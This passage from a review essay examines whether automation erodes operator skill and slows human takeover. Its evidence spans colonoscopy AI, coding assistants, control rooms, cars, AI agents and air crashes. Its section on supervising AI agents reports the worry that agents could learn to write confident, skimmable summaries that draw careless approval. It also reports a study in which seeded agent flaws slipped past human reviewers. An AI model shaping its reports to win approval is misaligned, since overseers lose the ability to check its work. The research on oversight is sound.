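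Simulator tests can overstate or understate how well pilots would fly in service. Ebbatson expected pilots to fly better in a test than in service, where an emergency takes them by surprise. Casner's test was in other respects harder than service, because the co-pilot knew about the experiment and had been told not to point out anything unusual. A real colleague might well have noticed that the altimeters disagreed.

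The pilots' age also matters. Those in Casner's experiment had done 73 per cent of their flying in aircraft with a flight management computer, leaving about 4,800 hours each without one. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand flying assumes that pilots once mastered it, and may not hold if airlines cut back that early training. Today's new pilots may never gain the experience that these 16 relied on. Bainbridge long ago raised the same concern about the generation that would follow the manual operators.

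Gan and Gan conclude that no existing evidence isolates the link between a change in someone's practice and their later performance without the machine. They propose following the same people over time, matching records of their work with repeated tests of what they can do unaided. Airlines could start fairly cheaply, because pilots already move from short-haul to long-haul fleets during their careers and visit a simulator every year. Testing pilots on the same simulated aircraft before the move and a year or two after it would remove the doubt about aircraft types and show whether the pilots who lost precision were the same ones who lost track of where they were.

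## Whether tools that only assist also erode skill

Advocates of amplification expect operators who keep performing a task to stay good at it. The NASA simulator study of airline pilots cannot test this, because the flight computer had taken over all their navigation. Colonoscopy with detection software is a fairer test. The doctor, called an endoscopist, searches the large intestine for growths with a camera on a flexible tube. The software analyses the same video and draws a box around anything that resembles a growth. The endoscopist still steers the camera, searches the picture and decides whether each box marks a real growth.

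The growths that matter most are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards or die of it.

### Unaided detection fell in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software late in 2021. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations in the three months before the software arrived with those on software-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the change to give the endoscopists time to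 get used to it. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Before the software was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When the software was on, the rate was 25.3 per cent. If the endoscopists were responsible for the whole fall, they missed adenomas in about one patient in 17 that they would have found a few months earlier.

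### Other explanations for the fall

The patients also changed. Those examined after the centres introduced the software were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference, and the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before. But Budzyń and colleagues did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the software to 1,382 after it, counting those done both with and without it. People from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex.

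The researchers could not rule out that the endoscopists were hurrying, because they had no record of how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera. The extra patients do not prove that the endoscopists were rushed, since some of these patients replaced screening patients.

Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which detection software raised adenoma detection by about eight percentage points. Yet the Polish endoscopists found adenomas less often with the software than they had without it a few months before, although chance could explain a difference of that size. If the difference was real, either their own performance had fallen by more than the software added, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

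Some of the fall may also have been a return to normal after an unusually good autumn. The centre that started highest, at 39.7 per cent, fell by 12.1 percentage points, while the two that started at about 22 per cent fell much less. The rate for the five women among the 19 endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4. Software seems unlikely to have damaged women's skill so much more than men's.

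The lack of a significant decline in two other measures is weaker evidence against a loss of skill than critics suggest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports their objection, which cites the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced adenomas. The number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about a fifth, the same proportion as the drop in the detection rate. It missed statistical significance because the counts vary so much between patients. Advanced adenomas held steady at about 0.06 per examination, but they were so rare that the true figure could have fallen or risen by nearly half.

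Even if the endoscopists did perform worse, they may not have lost any skill. They knew when the software was off, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people used to such help become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Both experiments concern attention, which can change within minutes.

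Three months is also a very short time for experts to lose a skill they were still using. The 734 examinations with software come to about 39 per endoscopist, and nearly half of the examinations after the software was introduced were still unaided. The pilots in the 1971 experiment kept most of their control skills after four months without flying. Whatever part of the fall was due to the endoscopists is therefore more likely to have come from reduced effort than from lost skill. Reduced effort should be easier to reverse, but it does the same harm to the patients being examined.

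### Norway, Japan and the American veterans' hospitals

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Other researchers have looked for deskilling in colonoscopy and have not found it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each endoscopist worked first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of five millimetres or more.

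| Endoscopists | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced group while it was on. Once it was removed, neither group performed significantly better or worse than before using it. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower afterwards than before, with a confidence interval from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. A modest loss is still possible, but one as large as the 31 per cent in Poland is unlikely.

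This is the most direct evidence against the Polish result, but it does not clearly contradict it. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The count also excluded polyps under five millimetres, which make up many of the extra polyps such software finds. And the Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the software is gone, but their trial cannot distinguish between no loss of skill and a loss that endoscopists quickly reversed by practising unaided.

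A Japanese hospital kept its software for much longer. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) report that the hospital installed the software in half of its examination rooms and tracked detection in both halves from 2021 to 2023. They analysed 4,712 patients, half from each kind of room, matched on their characteristics. In the rooms without software, endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved, and those who started with low rates did not change significantly. This study did measure unaided performance, and it found no decline. But endoscopists may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. To detect such a loss, the researchers would have needed to compare them with similar endoscopists who never used the software.

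A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), argues that the software's on-screen boxes distract endoscopists with trivial growths. That would be a fault in how people work with the tool, not a loss of skill. In the rooms without software, endoscopists found larger adenomas significantly more often and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter argues that the difference is too large and consistent to be chance, but the hospital may have sent sicker patients to those rooms, and an invasive cancer is presumably hard to overlook with or without the boxes.

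By far the largest study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration. It compared 42 facilities chosen at random to receive the software with 97 that did not receive it. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent where the software was available and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent elsewhere, which is good evidence that endoscopists with access to the software find more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues point out that unaided endoscopists in earlier trials may have found fewer adenomas because they used the software on other days. The American study avoids this problem because its comparison group did not have the software.

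However, the American researchers did not measure unaided performance, because they had no record of which examinations used the software. If the software adds eight points, as in the randomised trials, a rise of about four points would be compatible with a fall of about four points in what the endoscopists could find without it. If it adds only four points in ordinary practice, their unaided performance may not have fallen at all. Dominitz and colleagues therefore say that deskilling "remains undetermined".

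According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, a quarter of the 124 endoscopists who answered a survey worried about relying on the software too much. The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy the software for every facility. That decision is reasonable given the detection figures, but it will also remove the comparison group that researchers would need to look for lost skill.

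### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

All the Polish endoscopists had learned to find adenomas long before the software existed. A doctor who trains with the software on may never learn to find them unaided. A hospital that compared this doctor's current and earlier performance would see no decline, because the doctor would have never acquired the skill rather than lost it. Dominitz wonders whether trainees will learn to look for the software's green boxes instead of polyps.

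*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that company records of AI use are much better at showing how people use existing abilities than whether they are forming new ones. The Norwegian trial has a similar limitation. Its less experienced endoscopists had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when they started. Their unaided examinations at the end came on average about 17 months after those at the beginning, but were hardly any better after adjustment for differences between patients. The software may have held them back, or their skill may have already levelled off, as it did for trainees in an earlier study after about 300 examinations. Only a comparison with trainees who never used the software could distinguish between these explanations.

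*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment on this question with 52 software developers. They used the programming language Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could produce the complete, correct code on request. All of them then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

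The developers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 per cent. The developers with the assistant were not significantly faster, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The gap was largest in debugging, the ability to recognise that code is wrong and work out why. People also need this skill to supervise code that a machine has written. The developers who worked alone made more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

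The experiment was part of a programme at the AI company Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the result runs against the company's interest. But the quiz came straight after the task and covered less than an hour's learning. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the experiment does not show whether the gap would last. A developer who uses Trio every day for a year might catch up, or might keep asking the assistant and never need to catch up.

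Still, the experiment gives some support to Bainbridge's worry about the operators who would come after those who had run plants manually. Experienced endoscopists who have grown careless can probably recover with some practice, but those who never learned the skill need someone who has it to teach them.

### People also try less hard

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They let some participants use an AI assistant for a series of problems, then removed it without warning and immediately set everyone three more.

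In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of the final problems and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had worked alone solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. This comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants with an assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. In a second experiment, the researchers screened participants with an unaided test at the start instead. The solve rates were then closer, at 71 per cent for people who had used the assistant and 77 per cent for those who had not, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent.

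These experiments probably measured effort as much as ability, because people don't forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour, and especially since participants earned the same however many problems they solved. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working unaided feels harder than before. Endoscopists might search less carefully on days without the software for a similar reason, though they had much more at stake than people taking an online test. The researchers did not retest the online participants hours or days later, so the effect may be brief.

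A longer study suggests that tools that only assist may sometimes erode skill. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites work by Rani and colleagues, who followed people for a month as they judged whether claims were true. Dialogues with an AI improved their judgements at the time, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group, so boredom or harder claims could explain the decline.

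### A good team needs a skilled person

Tools that amplify human judgement also depend on the skill they are supposed to preserve. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

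When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and an AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people managed only 55 per cent alone and another AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the machine.

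If they are right, an aid that weakens its users' skill also makes them less able to correct it. Even users who keep their skill may fall behind as the AI improves, so a combination that once worked as it did in bird identification may come to work as it did in checking hotel reviews. However, the pattern comes from comparing different experiments, and nobody in them lost a skill over time.

The pattern also holds for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on it, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which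 fits the advice to divide tasks instead of having people check everything. Neither meta-analysis shows whether people keep their skills, because the experiments measured performance with the AI and not what people could do afterwards.

### Which ways of using a tool keep skill

The test of amplification given earlier was whether the operator or the machine forms the judgement first. The evidence only partly supports the idea that judging first and consulting the tool second also protects the operator's skill.

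Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the developers who had the assistant and grouped these developers by how they used it. The developers without the assistant averaged 67 per cent on the quiz.

| How they used the assistant | Developers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
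| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to check and debug their code | 4 | 24% |

The developers who asked the assistant only about concepts did their own thinking and learned about as much as those without an assistant. But the two with the highest scores let the assistant go first, and the four with the lowest relied on it to find and fix the problems in their code. Who went first seems to have mattered less than who worked out why the code did or did not work. These groups are very small, and the developers chose their own methods, so the more capable or curious ones may have asked better questions.

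The same doubt applies to Liu and colleagues' second experiment, in which people chose how to use an assistant. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about as many as people who had worked alone. But people who had an assistant and chose not to use it solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for people who never had one. Both groups had practised unaided, so those who chose not to use the assistant must have been abler or keener to begin with, even though the groups had done about equally well on the opening test. People who asked for hints may also have differed from those who asked for answers, so their higher score is not strong evidence that hints are better.

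An experiment in high-school mathematics avoids this problem because the researchers chose each student's type of help. *Verification Learning Theory* describes the results, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2025. When everyone later sat an exam without AI, those who had been free to ask a chatbot for anything during practice scored lower than those who had practised with no chatbot at all. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. This is the best evidence that a tool's design can protect learning, though it comes from teenagers acquiring a skill rather than experts trying to keep one.

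Telling people the correct answer afterwards may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better when participants got this feedback, and explanations from the AI were associated with good results only when participants got it too. These findings again concern performance with the AI. Cabitza and Vicente tried to measure what skill remains without it, in an experiment with 289 medical students that *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) re-examines. Some students saw only the AI's advice, some also saw how confident it was, and some learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. Cabitza and Vicente concluded that the kind of support affected what students learned about diagnosis. But the correct answer was "positive"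 in every unaided case chosen for the reanalysis, so students who had only become more inclined to answer "positive" would also have scored well.

None of these experiments required people to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's. This is difficult with detection software for colonoscopy, because it shows its answer immediately in a box on the screen. An endoscopist who wanted to judge first would have to inspect each stretch of bowel with the software off and then again with it on, which would make every examination longer.

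## Whether people can take over in time: the experiments

Operators who have kept all their skills can still take over too late. They have to notice that something is wrong, work out what the process and the automation are doing, decide on a response and carry it out, all within the time the situation allows.

Suppose two aircraft are flying straight at each other at the same height, each at 450 knots, and the software that should warn the controller has silently stopped working. They approach each other at 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute. If they are 60 nautical miles apart and must stay at least 5 apart, the controller has 55/15 ≈ 3.7 minutes before they come too close. A controller who takes three minutes to notice has about 40 seconds left for everything else, including for the pilots to turn or climb.

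Different things slow each stage. Operators notice a failure late when it sets off no alarm, when the machine has hardly ever failed before, or when other work keeps them busy. Their minds may also wander. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews research on how people's thoughts drift to unrelated matters while automation does the work.

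The American human factors researcher Mica Endsley treats detecting a failure and understanding the state of the system as separate problems. An operator may hear an alarm at once but still need minutes to understand what the system is doing. The process operators Bainbridge described came in early to gain this understanding.

Deciding takes longer when several explanations fit the same readings, or when the operator is used to relying on the system for decisions. Acting is usually the quickest stage, unless the operator's hands are occupied or they are out of practice. The stages can also overlap. A controller who does not yet know why the labels on the screen look wrong can keep aircraft at their current altitudes, which may give them time to find out.

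### Noticing that the machine has missed something

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people check automation less once they are used to it. In the experiment, 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand, and had to detect any malfunctions that an automated monitoring routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

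After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine was constantly reliable to the same degree detected substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Unchanging performance may therefore be enough to make people complacent, even if the machine is not excellent.

When the participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They were evidently able to watch it, but watched it less when they also had to fly. This is a sensible way to divide attention if the routine seldom misses anything. Pilots and controllers nearly always have other work, so the result with several tasks is closer to their situation. But the malfunctions must have come every few minutes, because otherwise the researchers could not have varied the share of them that the routine caught during a single session. The experiment therefore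 cannot show how alert people would be to a failure that happens once in five years.

### Recovering after the machine has been deciding

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system and varied how much control people kept. When the system failed, people had to decide for themselves. Those with a poorer picture of the situation, or lower "situation awareness", took longer to decide.

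Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people were passively taking in information instead of working things out. People with more automation did not report a lighter workload, so having less to do does not explain the result. Intermediate levels of automation seemed to preserve people's awareness better than full automation. Endsley and Kiris tested only a single task, whereas a control room operator has several and may need to recover from a failure in one while the others continue.

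A recent experiment found a similar delay in a task closer to air traffic control. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave people a simulated sector and automation that helped them detect conflicts between aircraft. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, participants had to prevent it themselves, and those who had been working with less automation did so faster.

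### Does more automation always mean a harder fall?

Engineering psychologists expect more automation to improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but to make performance worse when it fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain the idea and defend their 2014 test of it, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

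That meta-analysis ranked the versions of automation in each experiment from least to most automated and checked whether performance followed the same order. Its measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if more automation always goes with better performance and −1 if it always goes with worse. The average was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down. Operators' awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased.

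Only five of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown found that it got worse with more automation. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, performance after a failure hardly depended on the level of automation, and people with more automation had better awareness. The method also counted only whether differences were statistically significant, not how large they were, so a designer cannot tell from a tau of −0.34 whether operators will be one second or one minute slower.

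The sharpest result came from experiments that compared software that analyses information with software that selects actions. In air traffic control, the first kind might highlight two aircraft on converging paths, and the second might tell the controller to turn one of them left. Across these experiments, tau was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Wickens, Onnasch and their co-authors concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

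This would support advocates of amplification, who want the operator to keep making the decision. But six experiments crossed the boundary, and only two of them measured performance after a breakdown. Both came from the same group, which included two researchers who also wrote the meta-analysis. The conclusion is plausible and fits what Endsley and Kiris found about passive processing, but the estimate of −0.90 looks more precise than so little evidence can justify.

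The meta-analysis also found no level of automation that had only benefits. Each step up in automation seemed to add some risk when the machine failed, so designers have to decide how much routine performance to give up for better recovery from failures.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear control room

All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) instead tested licensed nuclear operators in a simulator of a whole plant. Crews followed procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system, both by hand and with three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system. They also had to deal with a valve that failed to close.

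More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at handling the failure, and it did not reduce their workload. Their measured awareness of the situation improved, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes this experiment and three others. In a 2009 study, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. None of them was familiar with automation that controlled the whole plant, so the researchers expected to see people out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases and asked process experts to examine each, but the expected decline in performance did not appear. In a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting how people dealt with failures. However, most of the participants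 were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone instead of in crews.

Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple laboratory tasks are a poor guide to complex work. They picked out the four experiments in the meta-analysis closest to such work. Only one of these, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and the degree of automation made no difference to that performance. But the team behind the meta-analysis cites another of the four, with airline pilots in a full simulator, as an example of the trade-off.

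Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can rank real work by its degree of automation. In a 1998 experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios this way. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classifications by counting and timing what the automatic devices and the operators did, and found that they could justify almost any ranking. If they are right, a designer may not be able to tell which of two control rooms is more prone to the lumberjack effect.

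Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment had not tested the effect. The valve failed, but the procedure system meant to help the crew kept working. A good assistant should help people deal with a broken valve, so there was no reason to expect the crew to do worse with more assistance. A proper test would have switched the procedure system off without warning or made it recommend a wrong step.

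They had other objections. The measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important, which an experienced operator could know without knowing the current readings. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference. The researchers had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure. Operators also reported more difficulties with being out of the loop when there was more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

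The reply is convincing about what failed, but the nuclear result is still useful. Plants often break down while their automation keeps running, and in that case more automation did not seem to leave trained crews helpless. The flaws in this test of professionals also do not make experiments on students evidence about professionals. Balfe reports in *Impact of Automation* that a study of experts working at three realistic levels of automation in a complex simulation did confirm some of the laboratory findings. Wickens and his colleagues themselves accept that nobody has settled how far the effect applies to complex work.

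Showing operators more of what the automation is doing might help them keep track of the situation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this worked for the automation of individual components, but not in their experiment with automation that carried out whole procedures. This may be because an operator can see the state of one pump at a glance, but has to follow a procedure step by step to understand why the automation has reached a particular step.

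### Taking the wheel back from a car

Drivers face the same problem with less time to respond. Some automated cars require the driver to watch the road the whole time. Others let the driver do something else, but the driver must be able to take over when the car alerts them. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 31 metres a second, so it covers more than 150 metres if the driver needs five seconds to take over.

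*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers on how people interact with automation. It reports that people take longer to resume control when they feel no time pressure, and respond more slowly when they are busy with another task.

Because time pressure affects how quickly drivers take over, a single figure for takeover time is hard to interpret. Drivers who take ten seconds when nothing is urgent may be slow, or may be checking their mirrors. Those who grab the wheel in two seconds because of an alarm have reached the last stage of the takeover but may not have completed the earlier ones, so they may be steering without knowing that a motorcycle is beside them. A manufacturer that based its warning time on how quickly drivers grasp the wheel would give them too little time to look.

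Takeover times measured in cars are probably a poor guide to control rooms. Drivers can see most of what they need through the windows, but a controller also needs to know what each pilot intends and which clearances are in force.

### People supervising AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to do it. Agents produce plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them. They also ask for permission so often that users approve requests without paying attention, which the paper calls "approval fatigue".

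Mitchell and her co-authors warn of a vicious circle if developers treat these approvals as evidence of good work and train new agents on them. The agents could learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that make careless approval even more likely. The paper presents no measurements of this happening.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a flaw that an automatic check caught, and in two it had a flaw that the check missed. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

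Participants fixed the silent flaw in only 28 of 71 cases. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failures for which the researchers had a rating. The researchers' count of how far each attempt got shows that people did not simply neglect to check.

| What the participant did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk that came from the task's requirements | 40 |
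| Produced evidence that exposed the flaw | 35 |
| Recognised the flaw | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants' attempts succeeded in other ways. In most of the failed attempts, the participant never found evidence of a flaw. In one task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a bill. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. Once people recognised a flaw, they nearly always fixed it, so in these tasks noticing a flaw was a much bigger obstacle than fixing it.

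Seeing the agent fail made people more careful only briefly, if at all. They fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive, but it resembles the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found. A single success seems to have been enough to restore trust.

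Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise. In the experiment, regular users of agents caught no more flaws than occasional users, which suggests that familiarity is not enough. Programming skill seemed to help, although the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent flaws, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent.

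People can still add something that agents lack. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes real experiments in which a person worked with several AI agents. The person noticed that the measurements stayed on a grid of 0.05 millimetres, although the settings allowed steps of 0.01. An agent then found and fixed the software fault. Agents were often good at tracing problems through code and logs, while the person could see that the results made no physical sense. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites work in which people and agents did better together, though simulated users needed more steps because of communication difficulties.

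### Failures that somebody planned

In nearly all these experiments, researchers chose the failures, because they need to know the correct response in advance to score what people do. The nuclear crews faced a stuck valve, the coders faced planted flaws, and even the secret instrument faults in NASA's test of Boeing 747 pilots came from a list. Such experiments can show whether people recover from a rare but foreseen fault. In an unanticipated situation, nobody knows the right response, and the operator may have to invent one. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes the related criticism that controlled studies of AI supervision mostly use artificial checking tasks.

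Participants also expect something to happen. After the first three coding tasks, the researchers showed people how they had done, and one participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Participants then fixed 51 per cent of the silent flaws, up from 28 per cent. They may have learned to check better, but they had also learned that the agent's work could contain hidden flaws. An operator whose system has worked for years gets no such warning, so people are probably more watchful in these experiments than they would be at work.

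Low stakes could have the opposite effect. Another participant admitted making less effort because the tasks did not seem important, whereas a controller responsible for hundreds of passengers has much more reason to concentrate.

Nobody staged the errors in the X-ray experiments, which avoids part of the problem. The person detected 12 per cent of the errors made by one group of agents in each of the first two experiments, and 26 per cent in the third. Agents caught many of the others. But people and agents had time to investigate, without the pressure of aircraft approaching each other. The percentages also leave out any errors that neither the person nor the agents found.

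## What operators did in real emergencies

In a real emergency, nobody has planned the failure or warned the operators, which removes two of the main doubts about takeover experiments. But each emergency happens only once, so although investigators can reconstruct what the operators did, they cannot show what better-practised operators would have done.

### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009 an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the official French account, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. About three and a half hours after take-off, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected. The flight computers also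 switched to a backup mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. The co-pilot who was flying instead raised it to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute. At 35,000 feet engines have little thrust to spare, so the aircraft could climb that fast only by losing speed. The other co-pilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The co-pilot who was flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough.

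The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and went on for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell, while the co-pilot mostly kept the nose up. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

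The pilots had noticed the original fault within about ten seconds, when one of them said they had lost the speeds. But their screens did not plainly show that the computers had detected inconsistent airspeed readings. The messages listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and one gave a maximum speed but no minimum. BEA suspects the pilot flying feared he was going too fast.

The stall warning then became misleading. Whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle to the air, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose could restore the readings and set off the warning again. At least twice, the pilot reacted by raising the nose again. The flight director had also reappeared just before the long warning began and was indicating a climb. BEA thinks the pilot probably tried to follow it, which would be automation bias.

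All three pilots had practised an airspeed failure in the simulator during the previous year or so, but at low altitude and without the stream of messages they faced over the Atlantic. The co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at cruising altitude. Since basic training, they had practised stalls only in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet, when they knew the warning was coming.

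This accident is only limited evidence that automation erodes skill, though people often cite it as proof. The co-pilots could hardly have lost the skill of flying by hand at high altitude if nobody had taught it to them. There is some evidence of wider weakness in manual flying, since an internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly, and the co-pilot who was flying had made only one landing in the previous 30 days. But above all, the crew needed to recognise what the aircraft was doing. The accident is also a poor test of judgement in unanticipated situations, because the manufacturer had foreseen the fault and written a procedure for it.

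### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010 a Qantas Airbus A380 was climbing through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore when one of its four engines burst. ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013), the official Australian report, traced the cause to an oil pipe with too thin a wall. The pipe cracked and leaked oil, which caught fire. The heat separated a turbine disc from its shaft, and the disc sped up until it broke apart. The debris seriously damaged the aircraft's structure and systems.

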